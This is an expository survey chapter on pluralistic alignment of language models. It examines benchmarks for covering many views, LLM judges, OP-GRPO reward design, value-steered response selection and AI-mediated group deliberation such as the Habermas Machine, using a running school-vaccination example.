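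A high score across many texts also doesn't show that any one of them covers the range of views. Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026), in *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, grouped the topics in human book reviews and checked which groups appeared at least once in a large set of generated reviews. With persona prompts, Gemini 2.5 reached 98.0% coverage. A chatbot that gave each parent a different one-sided answer could do equally well on such a test while failing every parent who wanted an overview.

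### Can a model replace the human raters?

Poole-Dayan and colleagues also tried to automate their benchmark. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a participant's written view and that person's ratings of seven answers, and asked it to predict the rating of the eighth. To save resources, they did this only for the 15 political questions. Gemini's predictions were off by 0.66 points on average. This was only slightly better than predicting the average of the person's other seven ratings, which was off by 0.70 and doesn't use the eighth answer's text.

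They nevertheless report a rank correlation of 0.88 between the automated and human scores, where 1 would mean that both put the models in exactly the same order. To get this figure, they replaced the human ratings of one model at a time with automated scores and averaged the eight results. The other seven models kept their human scores each time, so most of the order was bound to match. Placing the remaining model at random would give an average correlation of 0.84, so 0.88 is weak evidence that the automated scores agree with the human ones.

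A harder test is to rank all eight models by their predicted scores:

| Model | Human score | Human rank | Predicted score | Predicted rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.358 | 1 | 0.299 | 2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.309 | 2 | 0.262 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.289 | 3 | 0.226 | 6 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.282 | 4 | 0.292 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.268 | 5 | 0.197 | 8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.261 | 6 | 0.254 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.226 | 7 | 0.329 | 1 |
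| DeepSeek V3 | 0.219 | 8 | 0.224 | 7 |

The correlation between these two rankings is only 0.26, largely because the judge ranked Claude 3.7 Sonnet first and people ranked it seventh. Without that model, the correlation is 0.68. The human scores are close together and uncertain, so no judge could be expected to reproduce their order perfectly. But a developer who relied on the automated scores would have picked one of the models people liked least.

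Poole-Dayan and colleagues recommend using the judge to narrow a large set of candidate models to four or six before people rate them. On the figures above, the benefit is modest, since the judge's top four include three of the people's top four, and a random choice would include two on average. The judge also needs ratings from real participants as input, so it can assess new models only on questions that already have such ratings. Its accuracy differed slightly between supporters of different political parties, but not detectably by sex or ethnicity.

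Judges that read only the text can also be too lenient. Mundada and colleagues compared their judge with human raters on 100 pairs of an answer and a view, and the two agreed 80% of the time. In most of the errors, the judge accepted an opinion on the same topic that differed subtly from the reference. If the judge accepted half of the pairs, up to two in five of those acceptances may have been wrong. Mundada and colleagues argue that comparisons remain valid because the leniency affects all models alike. That is reasonable when they compare one model's answers with and without a stated belief, but between models, leniency could favour whichever one writes more vaguely. Scores from entailment models depend on which one the researchers choose, but these models may still rank methods consistently. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), the same system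 scored 31.4 in one configuration and 60.3 in another, but the order of the methods stayed the same.

Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSPECTRA*, tested some of the skills that a judge needs. They took 762 opinions on 100 topics from the debate site Kialo and had GPT-4o rewrite each one in five ways, in the style of Reddit comments. This gave them 3,810 arguments whose underlying opinions they knew. They then set three tasks for 12 models and for people:

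| Task | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Count the distinct opinions in a passage | 36.2% | 44.0% |
| Match an argument to its original opinion | 85.4% | 90.6% |
| Say which side a mixed passage favours | 76.4% | 85.6% |

On the passages where no model counted the opinions correctly, 71.5% of the wrong answers were too high, because the models counted paraphrases as separate opinions. A judge that did the same would count three views in an answer that stated A in three wordings. When matching arguments, the models usually found the right side of the debate but confused neighbouring opinions on that side, as a judge might confuse A with B in the school's case. They also misread passages that concede a point before arguing against it. Multi-view answers often have this structure ("While many parents want a requirement, others…"), so a judge could easily credit them with the wrong position.

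The models in this test are from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better. But even people matched the official count of opinions in a passage only 44% of the time, and were off by about one on average. If readers can't agree on how many views a passage contains, then coverage depends partly on how finely the evaluator divides them, and better models won't change that. A difference of a few points between two systems is then only weak evidence that one covers more views than the other.

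### Scores for newer models

The eight models in the human study came out in late 2024 and early 2025. Poole-Dayan and colleagues later used their automated judge to score three newer models on the political questions. Grok-4 scored 0.348, GPT-5.1 0.327 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.188. The original eight averaged 0.28 in the human study.

The judge's predictions differed from the human scores by about 0.05 on average and by 0.10 for Claude, so the gap between Grok-4 and GPT-5.1 is too small to be meaningful. Gemini 3 Pro's low score is more striking, especially since the judge was an earlier Gemini model and might have been expected to favour it. The newest of these models dates from November 2025, and no one has repeated the human study with their successors.

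## Training one model to give the multi-view answer

*Modular Pluralism* runs six community models and a combining model for every question. A single model that set out several views without being asked would need only one run, and no view could be dropped when the comments are summarized. Developers may not need special training for this if ordinary alignment training already teaches models to answer that way.

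### What ordinary alignment training already does

*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) argues that alignment already trains models, at least in part, to give several views in one answer. Aligned models give longer answers, so one answer might contain what the original model spread over several. The views may therefore survive even though an aligned model gives much the same answer each time someone asks a question.

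They compared three versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters: the base model, which was trained only to predict text; Llama 2 Chat, its aligned counterpart; and the base model with three sample conversations in its prompt. They tested them on 434 short questions on controversial topics and 50 open-ended ones, mostly from online forums. On the controversial questions, Chat's answers were about eleven times as long as the base model's, and GPT-4 rated their helpfulness at 4.78 out of 5, against 2.21 for the base model's.

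For each of Chat's answers, the researchers drew five answers from the base model and looked for information that Chat had left out. They measured how many words the two answers shared, and had GPT-4 rate how helpful each base answer was and whether Chat's answer made it redundant. The base answers with new information tended to be unhelpful. One in the paper's illustration was a block of computer-formatted data. If alignment had suppressed useful views, many base answers would have been both helpful and missing from Chat's answer.

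The word-overlap measure is weaker evidence than it looks. It divides the number of words found in both answers by the number found in either, so a 37-word answer that lies entirely within a 412-word one scores only 0.09. Short answers therefore seem to contain information that the longer answer lacks, and they are usually less helpful too. GPT-4's ratings avoid this problem, but a judge might rate an opinion as unhelpful because it is unpopular.

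In a separate test of the views themselves, GPT-4 sorted the answers to the controversial questions into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". Most of the base model's answers took one side. Chat's shifted markedly towards "both" and varied less from one attempt to the next, so the variety had moved from between answers to within them. But a "both" label doesn't show that a reply covers every view on a question like the school's, which has three answers. Presenting both sides may also be false balance, as with the question of whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark.

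Lake and colleagues also asked whether alignment had added anything the base model lacked. They prompted the base model with examples of Chat's answers and checked how closely the best of five attempts resembled Chat's answer to a new question. On the controversial questions, the word overlap rose from 0.11 with no examples to 0.27 with answers to similar questions. It reached 0.31 when the prompt also summarised the answer they wanted, close to the 0.36 overlap between Chat's own answers. Because the summary supplies the content, the last result shows that the base model can write such an answer, but not that it would produce those views without the summary.

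These results come from small 2023 models and two sets of English questions, and they cannot reveal views that the base model lacked. Later evidence is less encouraging. The eight aligned models in OvertonBench covered only 39% of people's views on average. Removing bad answers does not fully explain the loss of variety. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), Karouzos, Tan and Aletras found that 83% of the narrowing on one instruction-following test remained when they counted only correct answers, compared with 38% on a programming test.

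The content of the training data probably matters most. When Dierking and colleagues trained models toward one side of a value conflict, the models increasingly took that side in free-form answers as well. Ordinary alignment can produce balanced replies if raters reward them, but the method does not guarantee them.

### How OP-GRPO trains for coverage

In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic trained models to cover many views. In their method, OP-GRPO, a model writes several responses to a question, a program scores them against a list of reference views, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely.

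The reference views come from ValuePrism, a dataset of everyday situations such as "Playing video games instead of working when there's no work to do". For each situation, a language model wrote the relevant values, rights and duties, and human annotators assessed them. More than half of the 31,028 situations had at least one view that repeated another. In one, a legal objection and a moral objection were both about a violation of property rights. A model trained on these views could learn to give the same view more than once.

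To remove repeated views, the researchers used a small similarity model to flag pairs that might be repeats. Qwen3-14B, an openly available language model, then classified each flagged pair three times, and the researchers dropped one view if at least two of the three results were "repeat". On 100 test pairs, its labels matched human labels 90.5% of the time. The researchers discarded 247 situations that had only one or two views left. For another 3,284 with three or four, they used Qwen3-14B to write enough new views to make five, and people reviewed the additions. The share of situations without repeats rose from 48.0% to 90.8%.

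The program also has to recognise a reference view when the model words it differently. It does this with an embedding model that Fu and colleagues tuned on 15,328 sets of three sentences: a view, a restatement of it, and a different view about the same situation. The program also masks words that the question uses often, so that two views don't look alike merely because both mention vaccination.

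Suppose the reference views for the school's question are protecting others, family choice, medical exemptions, religious freedom and equal access to schooling. A response lists four views, with these invented similarities:

| View in the response | Closest reference view | Similarity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination protects classmates | Protecting others | 0.91 | Match |
| Parents should decide | Family choice | 0.88 | Match |
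| Families owe it to others to vaccinate | Protecting others | 0.84 | No match: the reference view already has a partner |
| Fewer sick days would save the school money | Equal access to schooling | 0.45 | No match: below the threshold of 0.70 |

A simpler program would pair each view in the response with its closest reference view and accept every pair above the threshold. It would find three matches here, although the response contains only two of the five reference views. *Mutual-best matching* prevents this many-to-one error by accepting a pair only if each view is the other's closest remaining match. The algorithm finds the highest similarity in the table, accepts that pair, removes both views and repeats until no similarity above 0.70 remains.

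The algorithm can still make mistakes. Once it has matched "protecting others", it can match the third view in the table to something else. If that view's similarity to "medical exemptions" were 0.72, the response would get credit for a view it never mentions.

To test the matching, the researchers paraphrased some reference views and counted a set as correct only if the program matched every paraphrase to its source. The tuned model with mutual-best matching got 94.4% of sets right, compared with 72.8% for the untuned model with simple matching. The best language model they tried as a judge got 81.6% right and took 16 times as long as the tuned matcher. However, paraphrases are easy to match, and a model in training will also produce views that are only similar to a reference view.

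### Working out the reward

Before the reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned each model on 16,000 examples with a fixed layout, in which a list of views is followed by a summary for the user. The program mainly scores the list. It calculates coverage by counting the reference views that have a match, and *uniqueness* by dividing the number of distinct views in the response by the total number listed.

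In the school example, coverage is 2/5 = 0.4. The first and third views in the table say much the same thing, so uniqueness is 3/4 = 0.75. The paper gives the total reward as

R = 1.5 × coverage + 0.3 × uniqueness + format,

which makes 0.600 + 0.225 = 0.825 before the format reward. That reward is worth up to 0.2 for using the layout correctly and mentioning the listed views by name in the summary. The program subtracts 0.2 from it for near-duplicate lines but never lets it fall below zero, so the repeated view could cancel it entirely.

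During training, the researchers replaced the first two terms with steps, so that tiny changes in similarity would have less effect on the reward:

| Coverage | Reward | Uniqueness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 or less | 0 |
| Above 0, below 0.2 | 0.3 | Above 0.6, up to 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 to below 0.4 | 0.6 | Above 0.8, below 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 to below 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 to below 0.8 | 1.2 | | |
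| 0.8 or more | 1.5 | | |

The response now scores 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0, assuming the repeat cancels the format reward. Deleting the repeated view would raise the total to 0.9 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.4. Replacing that view with religious freedom would raise the total to 1.7, because coverage would then be 0.6.

Because of the steps, covering four of five reference views earns the full 1.5, so the model gains nothing by adding the fifth, which could easily be the least common one.

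The reward also doesn't measure validity. The argument about saving money carries no penalty, and two more unsupported but distinct arguments would raise uniqueness from 3/4 to 5/6 and the reward by 0.1. In the paper's sample response about video games, the model lists ten views for a situation with five reference views, so at least half have no match. Some of those may be reasonable views missing from the reference list, but the program cannot distinguish them from invalid ones.

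The last step turns rewards into training signals. For each question, the program compares the reward Rᵢ of each response with those of the other responses in its group:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Aᵢ is called the *group-normalised advantage*. Suppose four responses score 0.7, 1.0, 1.4 and 1.7. Their mean is 1.2 and their standard deviation is 0.38, so their advantages are about −1.3, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.3. Training makes the last two responses more likely and the first two less likely. A response that scored 1.0 in a group with a mean below 1.0 would have a positive advantage, so the model keeps getting a useful signal as its responses improve. The method also limits the size of each update and penalises the model for moving far from its starting point.

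### One trained model against several cooperating ones

Fu and colleagues tested the models on 2,000 situations from the same dataset. An entailment model estimated how likely the answer was to express each reference view, and the researchers averaged the results on a scale from 0 to 100:

| System | Average entailment score |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, asked for an analysis | 16.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, asked for several perspectives | 27.2 |
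| Qwen2.5-3B after OP-GRPO | 46.7 |
| GPT-OSS (20 billion parameters), asked for several perspectives | 34.0 |
| *Modular Pluralism*, with Qwen3-14B as the combining model | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.2 |

The trained model has only about 3 billion parameters, yet it scored 19% higher than the modular system. Its prompt did not ask for several perspectives, and its summaries averaged 327 tokens, compared with 784 for the modular system's answers. GPT-5.4, judging general quality, also rated its answers slightly higher, at 4.54 out of 5 compared with 4.40.

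Much of the gain comes from the quality of the reward. On situations with five reference views, the full method scored 54.6. The same model trained with an untuned similarity model and simple matching scored 30.1, which is lower than the 33.2 the original model scored when asked for several perspectives.

However, the comparison favours OP-GRPO in two ways. First, the prompt for several perspectives suggests historical, technical, ethical, social, economic and future-oriented ones, whereas the reference views are values, rights and duties. A prompt for those might have worked considerably better. Second, the modular system's community models were trained on news and social media, while the OP-GRPO models were trained on ValuePrism.

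The 60 questions from OvertonBench are a fairer test because they come from outside ValuePrism. On these, the trained Qwen2.5-3B lost its 19% lead, scoring 0.359 against the modular system's 0.389. Qwen3-8B, also trained with OP-GRPO, scored 0.428. It beat the modular system, whose combining model alone is larger, but scored slightly below GPT-5.4, a strong general-purpose model, at 0.441.

Even these rankings are uncertain, because no people rated the answers. Fu and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge and asked it whether an answer contains at least one clear view that matches the person's own, whereas Poole-Dayan and colleagues had asked how far the whole answer represents the person's perspective. The new scores are therefore not comparable with the human ones. Fu and colleagues argue that the original wording favours answers that take a single side, but they present their version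 as an adjusted setting, not a replacement.

A single model takes less computation to run, but a modular system is easier to change, because the designer can add a missing community with one more small model. With OP-GRPO, the designer has to add the community's views to the reference lists and train the model again. Training the 8-billion-parameter version took eight high-end processors. The reinforcement learning also used 12,000 situations, so a school could not train a model on its own parents' answers to one question. A modular system also keeps the comments, so a reader can check whether the summary distorts them. The trained model's list of views allows a similar check, but it does not link the views to the communities that hold them.

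### Objections to the reference views

A model trained on machine-generated views may learn another model's estimate of what people believe. Fu and colleagues concede that ValuePrism may be biased towards the values of majority groups and that their models may inherit the bias. They reply that annotators from diverse social and demographic backgrounds validated the data. Validation helps remove bad views, but annotators who assess a finished list may not notice what is missing. Views that people wrote themselves, like the forum comments Mundada and colleagues collected, would be a better source, though the comments would bring the forum's biases.

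The views in ValuePrism are also a problem for questions like the school's, because they are mostly considerations, such as a right to privacy or a duty to others, rather than positions on what to do. An answer could mention all five considerations in the example above, and so get a full score for coverage, without saying that some parents want a requirement with exemptions (option B).

The reward also resembles the test, since both compare the model's output with views from ValuePrism. A model could therefore score well by learning the dataset's patterns, such as listing a few values, then some rights, then some duties. The sample responses follow this order. One of them, about stealing from a corrupt government, lists both a government's right to property and a duty not to steal, and justifies both by saying that theft takes something without permission.

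In reply, the researchers repeated the test with two other entailment models and a stricter pass mark. The trained Qwen2.5-3B still scored clearly higher than the modular system on situations with five reference views. On situations with ten, it scored about the same with one entailment model (25.8 against 26.0) and higher with the other (48.9 against 43.0). Scores also changed little across three styles of prompt, and the trained models still outscored the prompted ones when the researchers translated the situations into Chinese. These checks make it unlikely that the gains depend on one evaluator or one wording. But they all use the same kind of reference view, so only the OvertonBench questions address the objection directly, and the evidence from those questions is much weaker.

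A fixed list will also go out of date. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the Overton window shifts over time, but their reward uses the views that were in the dataset when training began. After a measles outbreak, for example, parents might start to debate whether unvaccinated pupils should stay at home for a few weeks. Developers of a modular system could capture this debate by retraining its community models on recent posts. An OP-GRPO model might mention the idea if its general training covered it, but it would not be rewarded for doing so until somebody updated the list and retrained the model.

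## Selecting one response

Some users want a single answer without the other views. A parent drafting a speech in favour of family choice needs the best version of that case, so the system should pick the value-conditioned response that fits it. The response succeeds if it represents that value faithfully. When a school sends one statement to every parent, nobody has named a value and the statement has to be acceptable to people who disagree, so the response should be judged by how much support it gets from the whole group.

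### Picking the response that fits a named value

In *Modular Pluralism*, every community model first comments on the question. The combining model L then receives a prompt that lists the comments and instructs it to select the one that best reflects the attribute the user named.

In *routing*, the system first chooses the community that seems to suit the question, and only that community's model writes a comment. This takes less computation than selection, which generates six comments and uses only one. But routing depends on predicting what a community's model will write, while selection is based on the comments themselves. For example, a router might send the parent's question to the model trained on right-leaning social media, where people often defend individual freedom, and that model might write about a parent's duty to protect children.

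The experiments favour selection. When ChatGPT had to judge whether a named value supports an action, opposes it or could do either, it was right 73.0% of the time with selection, 45.5% with routing and 60.0% with no comments, so a poorly chosen comment can evidently reduce accuracy. Timing may not explain the whole gap between selection and routing, since the selection prompt names the attribute and the router may have given it less weight.

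L then writes the reply, using the chosen comment as a guide. L does not have to copy the comment, so the reply can still drift towards the verdict L would have given without it. For example, the reply could begin with family choice and end by recommending a requirement. An evaluator therefore has to check both the selection and the reply.

Good selection also can't make up for a poor response. Zheng and colleagues built a system that selects among responses steered towards different values, and concluded that accuracy depends mainly on how faithfully the selected response expresses its value.

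The prompt requires L to choose a comment even if none fits. If a parent names religious freedom and no comment mentions religion, L will probably choose the comment about autonomy. The reply would then be that medical decisions belong to the family, which is not the reason the parent gave. A designer could avoid this by letting L answer "none of these" and then generating a new comment for the named value.

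### Matching several values at once

Most people care about more than one value. Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, let the user set a target level between 0 and 1 for each of several attributes. A language model scores every candidate response on each attribute, and a program picks the response whose scores s₁, …, sₙ are closest to the targets t₁, …, tₙ:

distance = √[(s₁ − t₁)² + … + (sₙ − tₙ)²].

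Suppose the three comments on school vaccination receive these invented scores, and two parents set different targets for protecting others and for autonomy:

| Comment | Protecting others | Autonomy | Distance from (0.3, 0.9) | Distance from (0.8, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m₁, require vaccination | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.06 | 0.45 |
| m₂, no requirement | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.86 |
| m₃, require with exemptions | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

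The parent who cares mostly about autonomy gets m₂, and the one who wants a good deal of both gets m₃. The scores do not depend on the targets, so the system can store the scores and serve both parents without running the language model again.

To make the scores more accurate, the prompt defines the attribute and includes five scored examples from similar questions. The model receives all the candidates together and writes a reason before each score.

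Adams and colleagues tested the method on two sets of existing responses. One contains chatbot replies to moral questions from Reddit, which crdworkers had labelled for six moral values, including care, liberty and authority. The other contains replies that people had rated for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A pick counted as correct if its human labels were the closest to the target. The researchers compared their method with simply describing the target in the prompt and asking the model to choose:

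| Attributes | Model size (parameters) | Target described in the prompt | Scoring and matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral values | 3 billion | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| Moral values | 70 billion | 54.8% | 58.9% |
| Qualities of the reply | 3 billion | 52.0% | 59.0% |
| Qualities of the reply | 70 billion | 57.2% | 68.4% |

Scoring and matching won every comparison, but choosing between two responses at random would be right half the time. On moral values, the method was only about 8 or 9 percentage points better than chance, and using a model more than 20 times as large added less than one point. The largest improvement was on qualities such as verbosity, which are not values in the school's sense. Noisy labels may partly explain the small gain on moral values, since only three crowdworkers judged each moral reply and their disagreements could cancel out.

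Describing the target in the prompt worked especially badly when the target set every attribute to zero. Language models tend to choose responses that score highly on every attribute, even when a user wants less of one. A program that only compares distances doesn't favor high scores, although the scores themselves may still be biased.

Developers can also train a single model to reason its way to a named perspective. *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2025) compared several ways to do this, including prompting for reasoning and fine-tuning on explanations written by people or by models. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards was the most accurate. In this method, a model writes out its reasoning and receives a reward when its final answer matches a known one. This method removes the need to generate and compare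 several comments, but it requires a known answer for each training question, which an open-ended speech about vaccination doesn't have.

### Testing whether the reply fits the people it names

The measure Δ, introduced earlier for personas, can also test a steered reply. It is positive if labelling the request with a group's name brings the model's answers closer to the group's own, and negative if it moves them further away. Wu and Bodhwani add that the improvement should persist when the label is reworded, that the model's unrelated abilities should not change, and that the label should have almost no effect where the groups agree.

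The last requirement catches errors that a test on divisive questions would miss. Suppose 95% of religious parents and 95% of secular parents want the school to announce any measles case. Without a label, the model answers yes 93% of the time. It answers yes 80% of the time when told to answer as a religious parent and 99% when told to answer as a secular parent. The Δ is −0.13 for religious parents and −0.02 for secular parents, so both labels make the model less accurate. They also create a 19-percentage-point gap between the answers for two groups that agree.

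When the user names a value rather than a group, there may be no survey to compare the reply with. The school could instead ask parents who put autonomy first whether the reply makes their case as they would.

Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, compared models with real subgroups in Singapore. They took 2,012 people's answers to 214 World Values Survey questions and divided the respondents by sex, age, ethnicity and religion into 98 overlapping subgroups, such as Chinese Buddhists. They gave each model a persona representing a subgroup and asked it to predict the subgroup's most common answer. The best model without extra training, GPT-4.1, was right only 57.4% of the time.

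The researchers then fine-tuned seven small open models on 50 of the subgroups and tested them on the other 48. The training subgroups combined identities such as sex and religion, and the test subgroups used new combinations such as ethnicity and religion. Average accuracy rose from 45.0% to 62.4%, and the best model reached 72.0%. Tan and colleagues conclude that models can work out the values of a new subgroup from its component identities.

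That conclusion may be too generous, because the same 214 questions appeared in training and testing. Every subgroup had the same most common answer to 49 of them. A model could therefore improve considerably by memorising the usual Singaporean answer to each question and ignoring the persona. A stricter test would hold out questions as well as subgroups, or run the trained models without a persona and calculate Δ.

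The 49 questions would also help detect differences that a model invents between subgroups. For example, the most common answer in every subgroup was that street violence was "not at all frequent" in the respondent's neighbourhood. A model that gave Malay and Chinese personas different answers would be inventing a difference between the groups' most common answers.

The improvement mostly disappeared when the models wrote freely, as a system for drafting speeches must. When another language model compared their replies with GPT-4.1's, training had raised their average win rate by 2.2 percentage points for matching the subgroup's values and by 1.1 points overall, and several of the individual changes were not statistically significant. Learning to pick the right number on a survey scale seems to do little to help a model argue as a member of the group would.

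The models were also less accurate for Malay, Indian and older personas than for young, Chinese and Christian ones. Tan and colleagues report that training narrowed the gaps in accuracy but widened the gaps in the size of the errors. This widening is relative. Among the subgroups defined by age and ethnicity, Malays aged 55 to 64 had the largest average error both before and after training, though it fell from 0.313 to 0.215 of the answer scale. The smallest average error fell from 0.232 to 0.145. The gap between the two shrank from 0.081 to 0.070, but it grew from 26% to 33% of the largest error.

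Even a model with a perfect score on this test would leave out the views of part of each subgroup, because the target is only the subgroup's most common answer. If 40% of Chinese Buddhists chose one answer and 35% another, a model that always gave the first would get full marks.

### Choosing for a whole group

When one response has to stand for everybody, the system needs a rule for weighing some people's approval against others' objections. Suppose the school has two draft statements. R1 calls for a vaccination requirement for every pupil. R2 proposes a free clinic first, with a requirement only if too few pupils are vaccinated by spring. The three groups of parents rate the drafts from 0 to 10:

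| Parents who prefer | Share | R1 | R2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (require) | 50% | 10 | 6 |
| B (require with exemptions) | 30% | 2 | 6 |
| C (no requirement) | 20% | 6 | 7 |
| Average | | 6.8 | 6.2 |
| Lowest rating | | 2 | 6 |

R1 has the higher average rating, 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 6 = 6.8, but R2's lowest rating from any group is higher than R1's. In economics, a *social welfare function* is a rule that combines individual ratings into one score for the group. The utilitarian function uses the average, and the Rawlsian function uses the lowest rating, after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for arrangements that are best for the worst-off.

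The two rules are the ends of a single scale. If group i makes up a share pᵢ of the parents and gives the rating uᵢ, then

W_α = (p₁u₁^(1−α) + … + pₙuₙ^(1−α))^(1/(1−α)),

where α says how much the school minds unequal ratings. At α = 0 this is the average. At α = 1 the formula would divide by zero, and the product u₁^p₁ × … × uₙ^pₙ takes its place. As α grows, W_α approaches the lowest rating:

| α | R1 | R2 | Choice |
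|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (average) | 6.80 | 6.20 | R1 |
| 0.5 | 6.23 | 6.19 | R1 |
| 1 (product) | 5.57 | 6.19 | R2 |
| Infinite (lowest rating) | 2.00 | 6.00 | R2 |

The choice switches when α is slightly above 0.5. Choosing α is a judgement about fairness, which the ratings can't settle. Averaging lets an enthusiastic half of the parents outweigh the strong objections of nearly a third. If only the lowest rating counts, a single parent can decide the result. For example, if one parent in a hundred rated R2 at 1, the school would have to choose R1, whose lowest rating is 2.

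### Writing statements that a group will accept

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, built a system that applies such a rule to statements it has just written. They recruited 3,211 people in the United Kingdom, mostly for groups of four or five, and asked them political questions such as whether to lower speed limits. For each question, the system worked as follows:

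1. Each participant wrote a short opinion.
2. A language model with 70 billion parameters read the opinions and wrote 16 candidate statements.
3. A reward model predicted how much each participant would agree with each candidate, given that person's opinion.
4. A program combined the predictions with a social welfare function and chose the candidate with the highest score.

Unlike the reward model in ordinary RLHF, this one takes into account who is rating. The researchers trained it on participants' ratings of earlier statements and fine-tuned the writing model on statements that participants rated as high quality.

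More than 70% of the time, groups preferred the chosen statements to those of the same model without fine-tuning. They also preferred the chosen statements to those of a fine-tuned model that wrote only one candidate, but by a smaller margin, so choosing among 16 candidates helped somewhat. Of the rounds where participants had started on different sides, 40.8% produced at least one statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with.

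To check that the statements reflected the group's own opinions, the researchers secretly left out one or two opinions. The people whose opinions were missing agreed with the statement 0.47 points less on a seven-point scale, but rated its quality about the same. If the system had just written sensible statements that most British people would accept, leaving out an opinion should have made little difference.

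The choice of social welfare function had no reliable effect on average agreement or on the lowest agreement in the group. The choice matters only when the candidates differ as sharply as R1 and R2, and 16 statements that one model writes from the same opinions may be too similar for it to matter. A designer who wants to protect the worst-off group may therefore achieve more by generating more varied candidates than by changing the function.

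Participants also preferred the best model-written statement to the best of the other participants' opinions 65% of the time. This comparison is weak because the participants had written to express their own views and had not been asked to win over the group.

### The Habermas Machine

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) compared a later system, the Habermas Machine, with people who were trying to win agreement. The system is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would agree.

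The system holds a simulated election. A language model writes candidate statements, and a reward model predicts how each participant would rank them. A voting rule then combines the rankings. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, an essay about the system, gives 32 as an example number of candidates and the Schulze method as an example rule.

Rankings are used because ratings are hard to compare. One parent's 6 may mean the same as another's 8, and a parent who understands the rule can gain influence by rating a disliked draft at 0. Rankings remove this advantage, but also information about how strongly people feel. With rankings alone, R1 and R2 would tie, because half of the parents prefer each. If one more parent preferred R1, it would win, even though 30% of the parents rated it 2.

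Tessler and colleagues needed a voting rule that would not let similar candidate statements split the vote. Suppose 60% of parents prefer statement S to statement T. The model then writes S′, which is almost identical to S. If each parent voted for one favourite, S and S′ might get 30% each and T would win with 40%. The Schulze method avoids this by comparing the statements in pairs. S and S′ each beat T by 60 to 40, so T can't win.

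Pairwise comparisons can also produce a cycle. Suppose 65% prefer X to Y, 60% prefer Y to Z, and 55% prefer Z to X. The Schulze method compares chains of pairwise victories, and the strength of a chain is its smallest majority. X ranks above Z because the chain from X through Y to Z has a strength of 60%, while Z's direct victory over X has a strength of 55%. X also ranks above Y because its direct victory has a strength of 65%, while the chain from Y through Z to X has a strength of 55%. X therefore wins.

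The participants then ranked several of the system's statements in a real election, and the same kind of rule determined the winner. They wrote private critiques of the winning statement. The system used the critiques to write revised statements, and the participants ranked those too. A full round on one question took about 15 minutes.

To compare the system with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator. The mediators were trained and could earn a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the Habermas Machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time, a modest lead. The system's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. The essay quotes the researchers' view that the main opportunity lies in deliberation that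 is "time-efficient, fair, and scalable", and adds that the system writes a statement in seconds, whereas the mediators took several minutes.

The critiques improved the statements. In three sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. To test whether people preferred the revisions only because they had worked on them, the researchers ran another experiment in which some revised statements came from a version of the system that was not given the critiques. Participants ranked the statements that used the critiques higher.

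The evidence on minority views is mixed. According to the essay, the initial statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, and the revised ones gave minority opinions more than their proportional weight. But when 155 outside raters compared the system's initial statements with the human mediators', their ratings showed no significant difference in whether the statements included the minority view or summarised the opinions fairly, though they rated the system's statements better at capturing the majority perspective. The mediators also had no critique round, so this comparison doesn't show whether a person could have used the critiques equally well.

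Participants' own views also converged, and support for the majority position rose. Views did not converge when people only read one another's opinions. Tessler and colleagues argue that bias in the AI did not cause these shifts. That leaves open whether the minority found the majority's reasons convincing or gave way after reading a fluent text that seemed to represent everyone's views. The second possibility would give a school reason to survey the parents before showing them any draft.

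The quality of the election also depends on how accurately the reward model predicts people's rankings. The essay warns that the model may misread people who write in non-standard English or struggle to express their views. Their simulated votes would then go to statements they dislike, and even a fair voting rule wouldn't correct the error. The essay suggests aggregation methods that allow for uncertainty about a person's preferences, but says these can't fully correct a biased model. The real vote among the participants provides some protection, although they can choose only from the statements that win the simulated vote.

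*Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, accepts the findings as statistically sound but objects to the direction of the work. It argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational elements of deliberation. The participants wrote to a machine in private and never had to answer one another. Parents who have argued face to face may understand each other better even if they agree on nothing, and measuring support for a statement would not show that.

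### Choosing several statements

A group that can't agree on one statement could choose several. Fish and colleagues (2023) developed this idea in a framework called *generative social choice*. A language model generates statements and predicts how people would rate them, and an algorithm selects a short list, or slate, that represents the group's factions in proportion to their size.

If n people share a slate of k statements, the algorithm assigns n/k people to each. It guarantees that no group of at least n/k people has a justified complaint. A group has a justified complaint if all its members would rate some other statement at or above a certain level but rate their assigned statements below that level.

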